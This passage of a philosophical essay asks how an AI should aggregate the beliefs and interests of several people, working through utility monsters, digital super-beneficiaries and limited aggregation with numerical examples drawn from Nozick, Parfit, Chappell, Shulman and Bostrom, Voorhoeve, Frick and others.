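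Agreement on probabilities can mislead when people agree only because each lacks what the other knows. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this problem, which Mongin and Pivato call *complementary ignorance*. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. Alice sees only that the first landed heads, and Bob sees only that the second did. Each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the coins match. A policy would give each of them 10 if the coins differ and take 5 from each if they match. Each expects to gain 2.5, so both support it. If the AI averages their beliefs, it also gets 50 per cent and adopts the policy, which is certain to hurt them both because both coins landed heads. The AI could have avoided this by asking them what they had seen.

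The restricted condition also does not cover many harmless agreements. Suppose a flood shelter is worth building if the chance of a flood is above 50 per cent, and Alice puts that chance at 60 per cent and Bob at 90. The condition does not apply because they disagree about the probability, even though neither is betting against the other. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a condition that covers this case. Everyone must prefer the change, and there must be at least one set of probabilities that, if they all held it, would justify each person's preference. A 70 per cent chance of a flood would justify the shelter for both Alice and Bob.

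The cake bet fails this test. Alice's preference for it makes sense only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob's only if it is below one third. The duel fails too, since the men cannot both have more than a five in six chance of winning. The paper treats beliefs differently from tastes because tastes cannot be wrong, whereas people with incompatible beliefs cannot all be right. The test still leaves many choices open. It gives the AI no reason to choose the bet over the split, but the split does not dominate the bet either, because Alice and Bob both prefer the bet. The probabilities that justify a choice also need not be ones that anybody believes.

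### Values by agreement, facts by evidence

Pivato and Tchouante object to using one theorem to derive both the AI's beliefs, which are a matter of evidence, and the weights it gives to people's interests, which are a matter of ethics. They see no reason why the same theorem should determine both, or why both should depend on the same data.

Pivato and Tchouante's unanimity condition relies on events about which people with very different beliefs nearly agree. Alice and Bob may disagree about how much a cake weighs, but if their beliefs are reasonably smooth, both will give about a 50 per cent chance that the tenth decimal digit of its weight is odd. Their probabilities get closer for later digits. The condition requires society to respect unanimity only in the limit of such a sequence. This is enough to prove that social welfare is a weighted sum of utilities, and it imposes no relation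 between society's beliefs and those of individuals. The result holds even for some people who do not maximise expected utility.

Pivato (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by counting only unanimous preferences that last as evidence accumulates. Alice and Bob's agreement to bet would not count, because one of them will no longer want the bet once the colour becomes clear. In both approaches, the designers must still decide where the AI's beliefs come from and how to set the weights.

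In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes that governments use betting markets to choose policies. Voters, through their representatives, choose a measure of national welfare. When someone proposes a policy, traders in two markets buy and sell assets that pay more the higher welfare turns out to be. Trades in one market stand only if the government adopts the policy, and trades in the other stand only if it does not. The government adopts the policy if prices show that traders expect higher welfare with it than without it. People who predict well earn money and move prices towards their forecasts, but they gain no extra votes on what counts as welfare.

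If traders in such markets expect the government to adopt a policy only when the economy is already doing well, prices will make the policy look good even if it has no effect. Rich traders may also try to push prices towards the decision they want, although Hanson replies that this gives better-informed traders a chance to profit by correcting the prices.

A bet of money can be as spurious as a bet of weight, since both sides may expect to win. But traders choose how much money to stake. If Alice and Bob fix equal weights and bet £10 on the colour of the cake, the robot splits the cake equally whoever wins. Bob may lose £10, but he still gets his half of the cake and has little reason to unplug the robot.

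## Does a weighted sum give everything to a utility monster?

Fixed weights prevent bets from giving one person all the influence, but maximizing the weighted sum can still give one person nearly all the resources, as in the extreme case of Nozick's utility monster.

### What Nozick objected to

In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick describes the utility monster in only two sentences. He imagines beings who gain enormously more utility from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. Utilitarianism then seems to require that everyone else "be sacrificed in the monster's maw" to increase total utility, a result he finds unacceptable.

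The excerpt is mainly about *side constraints*, which are limits on what we may do to someone no matter how much others would benefit. Nozick considers the view that these constraints protect people, but that animals may be sacrificed whenever the benefit exceeds the loss. He replies that people might be "utility devourers" with respect to animals, always gaining more than the animals lose. Under this view, animals would then almost always be sacrificed.

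Just before introducing the monster, Nozick rejects the principle that we may make one person suffer to spare another slightly greater suffering. This objection applies to ordinary people with ordinary feelings, and the monster only makes it more vivid. He also thinks that maximising average utility would not help, because it would let one person kill everyone else if doing so made him ecstatic enough.

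### Dividing 100 units

Suppose an AI has 100 units of a resource to divide between 99 people and one other being. A person with x units has a utility of √x, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The being has a utility of 10m from m units, so every extra unit adds 10. The AI maximises the unweighted sum of all 100 utilities.

1. For a person with x units, a little more of the resource adds utility at a rate of 1/(2√x) per unit. For the being, the rate is always 10.
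2. The AI raises the sum by moving resources from a person to the being as long as 1/(2√x) is below 10. It stops when x has fallen to 1/400, or 0.0025 units.
3. The 99 people keep 0.2475 units between them, and the being gets 99.7525.

The sum is then about 1,002, compared with 109 if everyone had one unit. Each person's utility is 0.05 instead of 1.

The result depends partly on the being's gains never diminishing and partly on the size of the numbers. The table changes each in turn.

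| The being's utility from m units | Its share | Each person's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10m | 99.75 | 0.0025 |
| m | 75.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5m | 1 | 1 |
| 10√m | 50.25 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the being gets ten times as much utility as a person from any given amount, but its gains diminish. It gets about half of the resource, and would get the same fraction of any larger total. In the other rows, its gains are constant, so it gets everything left after each person has the amount shown. With 1,000 units to divide, the being in the first row would get 999.75 and each person would still have 0.0025.

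Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, classifies monsters by the shape of these curves. A "universal" monster has a high constant gain and always comes first. One with a lower constant gain, like the being in the third row, lets other people reach a certain level before it takes the rest. Barta accepts unequal shares in themselves, since a tall person needs more food than a short one and a dying patient needs more urgent care. But he objects to a duty to supply one being endlessly, because nobody can supply an infinite amount. He concedes that this objection doesn't rule out a monster that wants only as much as there is.

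The size of the numbers matters because the sum uses the being's utilities without rescaling them. Suppose the AI first rescales everyone's utility to run from 0 with no units to 1 with all 100. A person's utility becomes √x/10 and the being's becomes m/100. An extra unit is then worth 0.01 to the being and more than that to any person with fewer than 25 units. Giving all 99 people 25 units each would take 2,475 units, but the AI has only 100, so the being gets nothing and each person gets about 1.01.

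Scaling removes the factor of 10. A being whose utility was a million times its share would also have a scaled utility of m/100, and would receive no food. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with both divisions because it doesn't specify the weights.

### Could anyone live such a life?

Derek Parfit doubted that the monster is possible. *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?* (Ponthiere, 2024) quotes a passage from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in which Parfit imagines billions of people kept on starvation rations so that one being can have everything else. A small part of that being's wealth would relieve a great deal of misery, so this arrangement could maximize total utility only if its life were millions of times better than anyone's we know. Parfit thinks we can't imagine such a life even dimly. If he is right, our reaction to the example is poor evidence against utilitarianism.

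A commenter on the forum post *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* makes a similar point by asking what risks people would take. If the monster's utility outweighs everyone else's misery, people should be willing to accept almost certain misery for a tiny chance of being the monster. In the 100-unit example, Harsanyi's impartial observer would have an expected utility of about 10 if the being got its 99.75 units, and 1.09 if all the shares were equal, so she should accept a 99 per cent chance of having almost nothing. If no life would be good enough for her to take that gamble, the being's utility is not 10m.

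Another commenter suspects that people who try to picture a utility monster really picture someone who falsely claims to be one. Parfit's doubt is about what lives are possible, but an AI acts on the numbers in its objective. If its designers overestimate how much Alice gains from each unit, or if it relies on her reports and she exaggerates, it will treat her as a utility monster even though she is an ordinary person.

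Ponthiere argues that Parfit misdescribed the monster. The allocation that maximizes a sum depends on how much each extra unit raises wellbeing, not on the level of wellbeing. If we subtract 2,000 from the monster's utility, it still gets 99.75 units, although its utility is then about −1,000 and it is much worse off than the people sacrificed to it.

This only partly answers Parfit. The being need not be better off than anyone else, but it must still gain more than everyone else loses. In the example, when the split moves away from equal shares, the 99 people lose a total of 94 and the being gains about 988. If there were billions of other people, the being's life with nearly everything would have to be enormously better than its life with an equal share. Ponthiere agrees with Parfit that no single person could be a monster, though for a different reason.

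### People who live longer

Ponthiere thinks a group could be a utility monster even if no single member would be. Suppose one group lives K times as long as another, and everyone gets the same utility from a given amount of resources in a given year. A person who lives longer spreads the same resources over more years, so each extra unit adds more to their lifetime utility. The sum is highest when everyone has the same amount per year of life, which gives each long-lived person K times as much as a short-lived one.

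Ponthiere calls a group a collective monster if the sum leaves everyone else with at most some fraction S of an equal share. For N short-lived and O long-lived people, this happens when

K ≥ 1/S + (1/S − 1) · N/O.

He applies this to Australia, where the median age at death is 84 for women and 78 for men. The half of the population that lives past the median lives about 40 per cent longer on average than the other half. With K = 1.4 and N = O, the shorter-lived people get 83 per cent of an equal share, which few would call predation. For them to get only 10 per cent of an equal share, the longer-lived half would have to live 19 times as long as they do. If only one person in a hundred were long-lived, that person would have to live 901 times as long as the others.

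Whether a given S is too low is a moral judgement, as Ponthiere says, and he thinks Nozick's objection doesn't depend on it. However little the transfer takes, Nozick rejects the reason for it, which is that one person's wellbeing responds more to resources than another's. Other critics object that a sum of utilities gives less to people who die young, who are already worse off.

### Does the comparison mean anything?

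Daniel Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that the monster's claim is meaningless if wellbeing is just the satisfaction of preferences. According to a summary of his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, utility only shows where an option stands in someone's ranking. If the numbers give only the order of the options, differences between them are meaningless even for one person, so nobody could gain "enormously more" than anyone else.

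The AI's utility functions do more than rank options, because they also represent choices among gambles. Hausman has a different argument for these functions. If they are unbounded, there is infinite room above and below every option, so we can't compare how high two people are on their scales. If they are bounded, he thinks the only correct comparison sets each person's lowest point at 0 and highest at 1, because someone at the bottom of their ranking has no preferences satisfied and nobody can have less than that. The scale must cover everything the person has conceived of, not only the available options.

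On this view the being in the example either can't be compared with people or gets no credit for the factor of 10. But Hausman thinks the scale gives implausible answers. For example, people who are good at imagining bliss would count as worse off than others in the same circumstances. He takes this as a reason to reject the idea that wellbeing is the satisfaction of preferences, and doesn't recommend the scale as a way to treat people fairly. A reader of the summary objected that the rule makes a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as valuable as a human's. Ruth Weintraub (1996), in a critical note with the same title, replies that Hausman's arguments for the scale from 0 to 1 fail. She adds that his requirement that a theory of wellbeing allow ethically acceptable comparisons could undermine other plausible theories too.

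Hausman's argument doesn't rule out a utility monster if wellbeing is something other than satisfied preferences. If wellbeing is pleasure, it makes sense to say that one being gets more of it from each unit of resources, even if we have no good way to measure it.

### Scales, caps and greater needs

Scaling utilities from 0 to 1 can also fail people who need more than others. Suppose that 99 people live comfortably without the resource and each get a utility of √x from x units of it as a luxury. One patient will die without 30 units of it as medicine. If shares can range from 0 to 100 units, each luxury user's scaled utility is √x/10, and the patient's is 0 if he dies and 1 if he survives. Treating him adds 1 to the sum, but it cuts each of the others' shares from 1.01 units to 0.71, which lowers their total scaled utility by 1.63. Because that loss is larger than the gain, the AI lets him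 die.

The AI would treat the patient if the scales covered all possible outcomes, including the other people's deaths. If 100 units of luxury made up only a tenth of the distance between death and the best life anyone could have, the others would lose about 0.16 in total, while the patient would gain 0.9. As with the children and their toys, the result depends heavily on which outcomes set the ends of the scale.

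A cap on utility is more selective. If the being's utility rises by 10 per unit but stops rising after 5 units, the AI gives it 5 and divides the other 95 among the people. Parfit's doubt suggests that real wellbeing may have such a limit, though a limit on how bad a life can be is harder to believe in.

### A monster in agony

Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021) is based on that asymmetry. Chappell first sets aside two objections that apply to the monster and to many other examples: that morality shouldn't demand so much sacrifice, and that we may not violate people's rights. The remaining objection is that it seems absurd to let one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's.

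He doubts that anyone can imagine a life good enough to do that, even a very long one. Giving up fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred years or instant death seems irrational, so a hundred extra years seem less than twice as valuable as fifty. He suggests that people can complete their most important projects in a normal lifespan, and that later years add less.

Chappell therefore imagines a being that can't die and suffers intensely at every moment. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of agony. If nobody yet owns the resources, he finds it plausible that the being should get all of them. He then imagines a harder case for utilitarians, in which humanity has only a few years left and could die early to relieve the being's suffering. He grants that the answer is less obvious, but thinks utilitarians can defend the sacrifice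 without embarrassment, since otherwise the being has to suffer merely because others had the resources first.

People can disagree even about this case. Suppose the being has a wellbeing of −220 and nine others are at −200. The AI has ten units of a resource, and each unit can raise the being's wellbeing by two points or anyone else's by one. Giving all ten units to the being raises it to −200, level with the others. Giving one unit to each individual leaves the being at −218 and the others at −199. Some people prefer the equal distribution. Chappell thinks that distribution is unfair to those with greater needs, though he isn't certain.

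Chappell offers two explanations of why people accept the suffering monster and reject Nozick's. Either they can't really imagine Nozick's monster, or they believe that benefits matter more to people who are worse off. A plain sum can't express this second view, called prioritarianism, because the sum ignores how well off each being already is. An AI that uses a plain sum and feeds the being in agony will also feed the one in bliss if their gains per unit are equal.

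### Favouring the worse off

A sum can favour the worse off if the AI transforms each person's utility before adding, maximising Σ g(u_i), where g is *concave*. A concave function, such as the square root or the logarithm, rises more slowly as utility increases. Like Epstein and Segal's rule, this requires each person's utility scale to have a meaningful zero.

The table shows what this does in the 100-unit example. It also includes a being that is hard to help, with a utility of only 0.01m. The 99 people still have a utility of √x.

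| What the AI maximises | Share of the being with utility 10m | Share of the being with utility 0.01m |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 99.75 | 0 |
| Sum of their square roots | 25.9 | 0.04 |
| Sum of their logarithms | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Utility of the worst-off | 0.10 | 62 |
| Sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

Taking square roots reduces the monster's share from nearly everything to about a quarter. With logarithms, the factor of 10 makes no difference, because log(10m) is log m plus a constant. The monster still gets twice as much as a person, since its gains don't diminish.

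Favouring the worse off too strongly creates a different monster. Maximin gives 62 of the 100 units to the being that is hardest to help, leaving each person with 0.38, while the plain sum gives that being nothing. Chappell credits the philosopher Theron Pummer with a similar "priority monster", so much worse off than everyone else that the slightest relief to it could justify great harm to others. A commenter on *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* gives people with severe illnesses as a real example of those who are hard to help, since they need thousands of dollars to satisfy basic preferences that others satisfy almost for free.

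That post proposes treating total utility and equality as separate values. The more there is of one, the less a further increase in it is worth relative to the other. The monster would then always share something in the best available world. But a world in which a sufficiently talented monster enslaves everyone could still count as better than one in which a less talented monster shares.

The transformed sum also has a drawback when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the AI adds the square roots of Alice's and Bob's utilities, and can choose either (4, 4) for certain or a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10).

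- The certain option scores √4 + √4 = 4.
- Either result of the toss scores √10 + √0, or about 3.16, so the toss scores 3.16 as well.

The AI chooses (4, 4), although Alice and Bob each expect 5 from the toss and would both prefer it. Mennen warned about this kind of choice, which makes everyone worse off in expectation. The AI would choose even 2.6 each for certain over the toss.

Avoiding an unequal result is only part of why the AI refuses the toss. Suppose the coin instead decides whether both Alice and Bob get 10 or both get nothing. They are now certain to end up equal, and each still expects 5. The toss scores ½ · (√10 + √10), which is again 3.16, and the AI still refuses it. An AI that served Alice alone would refuse it too. The square root makes the AI more cautious on people's behalf than they are themselves, because it adds to any caution already in their utility functions.

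The AI can avoid this by taking the square roots of expected utilities. The toss between the two favourites then scores √5 + √5, or about 4.47, and the AI chooses it. But such an AI no longer maximises the expected value of any utility function of its own. As with Epstein and Segal's rule, it must also commit itself before the toss, or it may later prefer to take back the winner's gains. Either way, the AI's designers must give up something Harsanyi assumed and still decide how concave g should be.

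### Digital minds

Assuming that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that computers could one day run minds with something like the monster's capacities. They use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that turns resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans do, because "monster" may insult beings with great needs or very good lives. They distinguish super-beneficiaries from beings whose interests count for more because of their higher moral status, a possibility that some philosophers reject.

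"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways in which digital minds could be super-beneficiaries. Some involve energy use or speed. The energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year, and a fast computer might fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Other ways depend on what wellbeing is. If it is pleasure, designers might remove the boredom and tolerance that limit human enjoyment. Evolution may also have made human pain more intense than human pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can cause an animal to lose all its future offspring, while no single meal adds as many. A designed mind need not inherit that imbalance. If wellbeing is the satisfaction of preferences, a mind might want only that there be at least fourteen stars, which is already true.

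Very strong preferences are less certain to give a being more influence. Shulman and Bostrom note that methods designed to give everyone equal say mostly prevent this. They object that these methods might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind, and that powerful parties may not accept equal weights. If bargaining sets the weights instead, the result comes close to "might makes right".

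Scaling utilities doesn't stop a digital mind from gaining a larger share by copying itself. Suppose the AI scales everyone's utility from 0 to 1, and a digital mind with the same utility function as a person copies itself until there are 9,901 of them alongside 99 people. Each person and each copy gets 0.01 units, so the copies have 99 per cent of the resource. No single copy is a utility monster, but each person gets a hundredth of what an equal division among the 99 people and the original mind would have given. Rules that value equality don't help, because the shares are already equal. A commenter on the forum post on equality described one monster containing 10⁴⁰ processes, each as intelligent as a human. The post's author replied that this would really be many people piloting a giant robot.

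Shulman and Bostrom think people who reject utilitarianism also face the problem. If digital minds could claim a universal basic income, a fast-growing population of them could exhaust the budget or reduce the payment below what a human needs to live. If they had equal votes, the digital minds could also control the government.

One response is never to create such minds. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the view that morality concerns only people who already exist, which would give us no duty to create super-beneficiaries. But that view also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations. They prefer a compromise, and compare three policies:

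- Humans get all the resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

For someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing, the third option is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that for humans it may also be more than 90 per cent as good as the first, because they expect an economy with digital minds to be vastly richer than today's.

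A weighted sum can produce this compromise, but only for a particular total. If there are a million units to share and the being with utility 10m has a weight of one twentieth, each of the 99 people gets one unit and the being gets about 99.99 per cent of the total. With a hundred million units, the people still get one each, and their combined share falls to about 0.0001 per cent. To promise humans a fixed percentage, the designers must adjust the weights as wealth grows or guarantee the percentage separately.

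To keep the compromise stable, Shulman and Bostrom consider rules that we might accept for ourselves if we had the same abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, a state might require parents to post a bond to cover each child's needs, or limit the number of births. Anyone who could copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. Shulman and Bostrom also propose two principles against discrimination, under which beings with the same functions and experiences should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.

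Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of minds that want to uphold human rights and privileges, but are unsure whether it is acceptable to engineer consent this way. We would hesitate to engineer children's consent through their genes. They answer that the makers of a digital mind have to give it some preferences, and might be able to do so without causing the inner conflict a human could suffer.

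These claims are all about possible beings. They don't show that any existing machine has wellbeing, and an AI that assigned a machine a large utility based on that machine's own reports would risk giving resources to something that only appears to be a utility monster.

### An AI that serves only humans

The threat is smaller if all the principals are human. People gain less from each additional unit of most resources, and nobody can make thousands of adult copies of themselves. By Ponthiere's figures, long lives don't concentrate resources enough to matter much. Even a person who got ten times as much utility as everyone else from the same amount would take only about half of the units in the 100-unit example, and such a person probably doesn't exist.

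But a large weight has the same effect as a large utility. After the robot saw the red cake, Alice had nine times Bob's weight. Suppose the robot then divides 100 units between them, and each gets a utility of √x from x units. The sum 9√a + √b is highest when Alice has 81 times as much as Bob, so she gets 98.8 units and he gets 1.2. Setting weights by predictive accuracy can therefore turn an ordinary person into something like a utility monster, and so can a careless choice of scale.

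The principals would probably refuse a policy if they expected this result. A commenter on the post about equality points out that most people can agree to social insurance beforehand, because they or someone they love may need it. They have no such reason to support a monster they know they will never be. This could justify giving the patient his 30 units of medicine while refusing the being its 99.75. This argument is weaker for someone whose illness is already known when the negotiations begin, because the healthy principals then know they won't share it.

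Nozick's more general objection still applies. An AI that maximizes a weighted sum will take something from Bob whenever Alice's weighted gain is even slightly larger than Bob's weighted loss, and Nozick would object even if Bob lost very little. Designers who agree with him could forbid the AI to take certain things from anyone, whatever the sum. They would then have to decide what belongs to Bob, which is difficult when the AI is dividing something that nobody owns yet. An AI with only human principals gives animals no weight of their own, so its treatment of them depends on how much people care about them.

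## May many small gains outweigh one great loss?

A weighted sum can favor giving a utility monster nearly everything because the monster gains so much. It can also favor sacrificing one person for tiny gains to many others. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Sparing him an hour of severe pain would require interrupting the broadcast of a football match that a great many people are watching.

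Suppose an AI runs the station and gives everyone equal weight. Jones's hour of pain counts as a loss of 1,000, and each viewer's pleasure counts as a gain of 0.01. With more than 100,000 viewers, the total gain exceeds Jones's loss, so the AI leaves him in pain. With a hundred million, the gain is a thousand times his loss. Counting his pain more heavily only raises the number of viewers required. Scaling everyone's utility from 0 to 1 doesn't change the outcome either when there are enough viewers, because each one still gains something.

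### Adding up everything or nothing

The philosopher Alastair Norcross accepts this result, arguing in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that enough headaches are worse than one death. A death is less bad than some large number of slightly smaller harms, those are together less bad than a larger number of still smaller harms, and so on down to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, the headaches are worse than the death. He adds that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people accept a higher one for the convenience of millions of drivers. But unlike Jones, the people the higher limit will kill cannot be identified in advance.

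John Taurek took the opposite view in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). If a drug could save either one person who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each, he would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. He argued that nobody suffers the five people's combined loss, and the same reasoning applies to the viewers' combined disappointment.

Scanlon also compares people one at a time, but he would save the five. His theory, *contractualism*, holds that an act is right if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that this means satisfying the strongest individual claim, so Jones's claim takes priority over those of any number of viewers. The drawback is that saving one person from death would also take priority over saving a million from paralysis.

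### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave the best-known reason for refusing to add up different people's gains and losses. A person may sensibly accept an hour at the dentist to avoid worse pain later. Rawls argued that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, and that utilitarianism therefore "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Unlike the dentist's patient, who benefits later, Jones gets nothing from the viewers' enjoyment. Nozick made the same point about compensation.

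Chappell and Meissner (2023) reply in *The Separateness of Persons Objection* that the people who benefit are separate individuals too, each with only one life. They quote Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who point out that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help people in need already accepts some uncompensated losses.

Another version of the charge is that utilitarians treat people as replaceable. If there were two poison victims and enough antidote for one, someone who cared only about the total might feel as indifferent about whom to save as about choosing between a $20 note and two tens. Chappell answers that a utilitarian can value each person separately and be torn between them. That is a good answer about what a person should feel, but an AI that maximises the sum will make the same choices whether or not anything in it corresponds to being torn, so the objection to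 such an AI has to be about which trades it makes.

Derek Parfit suggested that we side with Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers, so the example would support prioritarianism. He supported this with cases in which the small gains go to badly off people. For example, it seems clearly better to give a million children with cancer five more years of life each than to give one adult fifty more years, even though the adult gains the most. But if prioritarianism gives only finite extra weight to the worse off, some number of viewers will still outweigh Jones. Chappell and Meissner think utilitarians can accept this, because people hardly distinguish a million from a billion intuitively, so their intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable.

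Parfit also showed that refusing to add up small gains can leave everyone worse off. Suppose an AI always prefers giving one person an extra year of life to giving everyone else an extra minute. In a community of just over a million people, it faces this choice once for each person, so everyone gains a year. If it had chosen the minutes every time, everyone would have gained about two years, since a year contains only about half a million minutes. Maximin also left everyone worse off when the AI applied it to Alice and Bob one day at a time.

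### Counting only claims that are close enough

Many people want to add in some cases and not in others. They would save a large number of people from paralysis rather than one from death, but wouldn't let anyone die to prevent headaches, however many. This view is *limited aggregation*. Frances Kamm defended an early form of it, and Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed it into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims:

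1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help. It is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
2. A claim is *relevant* only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing against it.
3. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2017) proposes that a claim is strong enough to count if we could sympathise with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We could sympathise with someone who would rather avoid paralysis than save a stranger's life, but not with a viewer who would rather watch the match than end Jones's agony.

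Suppose a claim against death has a strength of 100, one against severe impairment 10.1 and one against mild impairment 2, and the rule treats a claim as relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the competing claim. Ten people facing severe impairment then outweigh one facing death, by 101 to 100. A hundred people facing mild impairment outweigh those ten, by 200 to 101. But the one facing death outweighs the hundred, because their claims are too weak to be relevant. An AI with these priorities ranks the three groups in a circle, so it has no utility function and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to it.

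Its choice between two groups can also depend on whether it could help a third, even if it doesn't. It saves the hundred if it can save only the ten or the hundred, but it saves the ten if it could save the dying person instead. Voorhoeve and Kamm defend this by arguing that it would be disrespectful to let someone die in order to prevent mild impairments, but not to prevent severe ones.

Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, finds that defence convincing but raises a different problem. When people in the same group have claims of different strengths, the rule needs an *anchor*, a claim to measure the others against. The anchor could be the strongest claim in the opposing group or the strongest in either group. The table applies both versions and a plain sum to cases like Tomlin's, using the strengths above.

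| Group A | Group B | Anchor: strongest opposing claim | Anchor: strongest claim in either group | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 10 severe | Save B | Save B | Save B |
| 1 death, 1 mild | 10 severe, 1 billion mild | **Save A** | Save B | Save B |
| 100 mild | 10 severe | Save A | Save A | Save A |
| 100 mild, 1 death | 10 severe | Save A | **Save B** | Save A |

In the second row, the mild claim in group A competes only with severe claims, so it counts and raises A's total to 102. The billion mild claims in group B compete with a death, so none of them counts and B's total stays at 101. Adding one mild claim to A and a billion to B therefore switches the choice from B to A.

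The other anchor fails in the last row. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew heading to the hundred people in group A, who learn that someone in that group is also dying. Because a death is now at stake, the hundred claims no longer count. The crew's ethics adviser therefore orders them to turn the boat around, which leaves the dying person worse off than if the crew had never heard of him.

Joe Horton argues from problems like these that limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma". Either it allows the kind of reversal in the second row, or it lets two groups that each lose separately win when they are combined, even though the groups that beat them are combined too. Hart (2025) replies in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma* that the view can avoid one of these problems and survive the other.

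A series of choices causes further trouble. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, assumes that 20 arms outweigh a life and 20 fingers outweigh an arm, but that no number of fingers outweighs a life. An AI with these priorities must choose between islands on three days:

| Day | It saves | It gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

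By the end it has saved exactly half as many lives, arms and fingers as it would have by making the opposite choice each day.

Wu nevertheless defends limited aggregation, arguing that a series of choices need not be right even if each choice in it is. In one of his examples, someone in pain should accept another second of it if this spares a hundred people an hour of pain each. But morality doesn't require that person to accept decades of agony made up of such seconds. This is plausible when the person choosing is the one who suffers, but it is less helpful for an AI choosing between islands, since the AI gives up nothing of its own. If the AI knows all three choices in advance, it should plan them together.

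### When nobody knows who the victim will be

The argument from risk is meant to justify the sacrifice of Jones by appeal to unanimous agreement. Suppose a million people watch football, and each is equally likely to be the one who has the accident. Under a policy of never interrupting a match, each expects to lose 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001 and to gain about 0.01, so all million would accept the policy. If the AI respects their agreement, it leaves Jones in pain when the accident happens.

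Jones's defenders can object that he isn't a random viewer by then. He is the man on the floor, and he certainly doesn't agree. But Harsanyi's conditions lead to the same result without any earlier commitment:

1. By unanimity, continuing the match at the expense of a randomly chosen person is better than interrupting it.
2. If the AI treats people alike, continuing at Jones's expense is as good as continuing at anybody else's.
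3. By the independence condition, a random choice among equally good options is as good as each of them.
4. Continuing at Jones's expense is therefore better than interrupting the match.

Someone who would accept the shared risk but rescue Jones has to reject the third step, as Diamond did with his coin.

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, similarly uses risk to argue against limited aggregation. In Wu's version of the argument, you can cure a stranger's headache at a one-in-a-zillion risk of killing someone else. This seems permissible, since people drive to the shops for aspirin, which also carries a small risk of killing someone. The argument then supposes a corridor with a zillion buttons, each of which cures one headache and gives another person one ticket in a zillion-ticket lottery whose winner dies. If each press is permissible, pressing them all seems permissible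 too, but that would be certain to kill someone to cure headaches.

Under Johann Frick's *ex ante contractualism*, the answer depends on whether we know who the victim is. Frick compares people's claims one at a time, but measures each claim by what that person can expect before the choice is made. Rüger explains the view with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. In this example, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0.

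| Vaccine | Result | Expected utility of the worst-placed child | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with a paralysed leg | 8 | 8 million |
| 2 | Each child has a separate 0.1% risk of death | 9.99 | 9.99 million |
| 3 | 1,000 children, already identified, die | 0 | 9.99 million |

Frick ranks vaccine 2 first and vaccine 3 last, whereas a plain sum ranks the two equally. *Ex post* contractualists, who consider the strongest complaint anyone will have after the outcome is known, choose vaccine 1, because someone will almost certainly die under either of the others. Frick's ranking seems the most sensible, because a parent thinking only of one child would choose vaccine 2, and the AI could tell every family that it had made the same choice.

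Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either shoot one of them, Zeta, or injure the other 25, lowering each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see Zeta in her box, contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the fatal one, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 with the shooting and 9.52 with the injuries, so Frick's view favours the shooting. Rüger finds no reason why opaque glass should matter so much, and concludes that the view adds up small harms after all.

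This is a practical problem for an AI, which can often find out who the victim is. Every hostage would do better, in expectation, if the AI didn't look inside the boxes, because once it saw Zeta it would choose the injuries. Frick allows an AI to skip a very expensive test. But when looking costs little, every hostage still has a reason to want the AI not to look, and it is hard to see how avoiding the sight of Zeta could be a way of respecting her.

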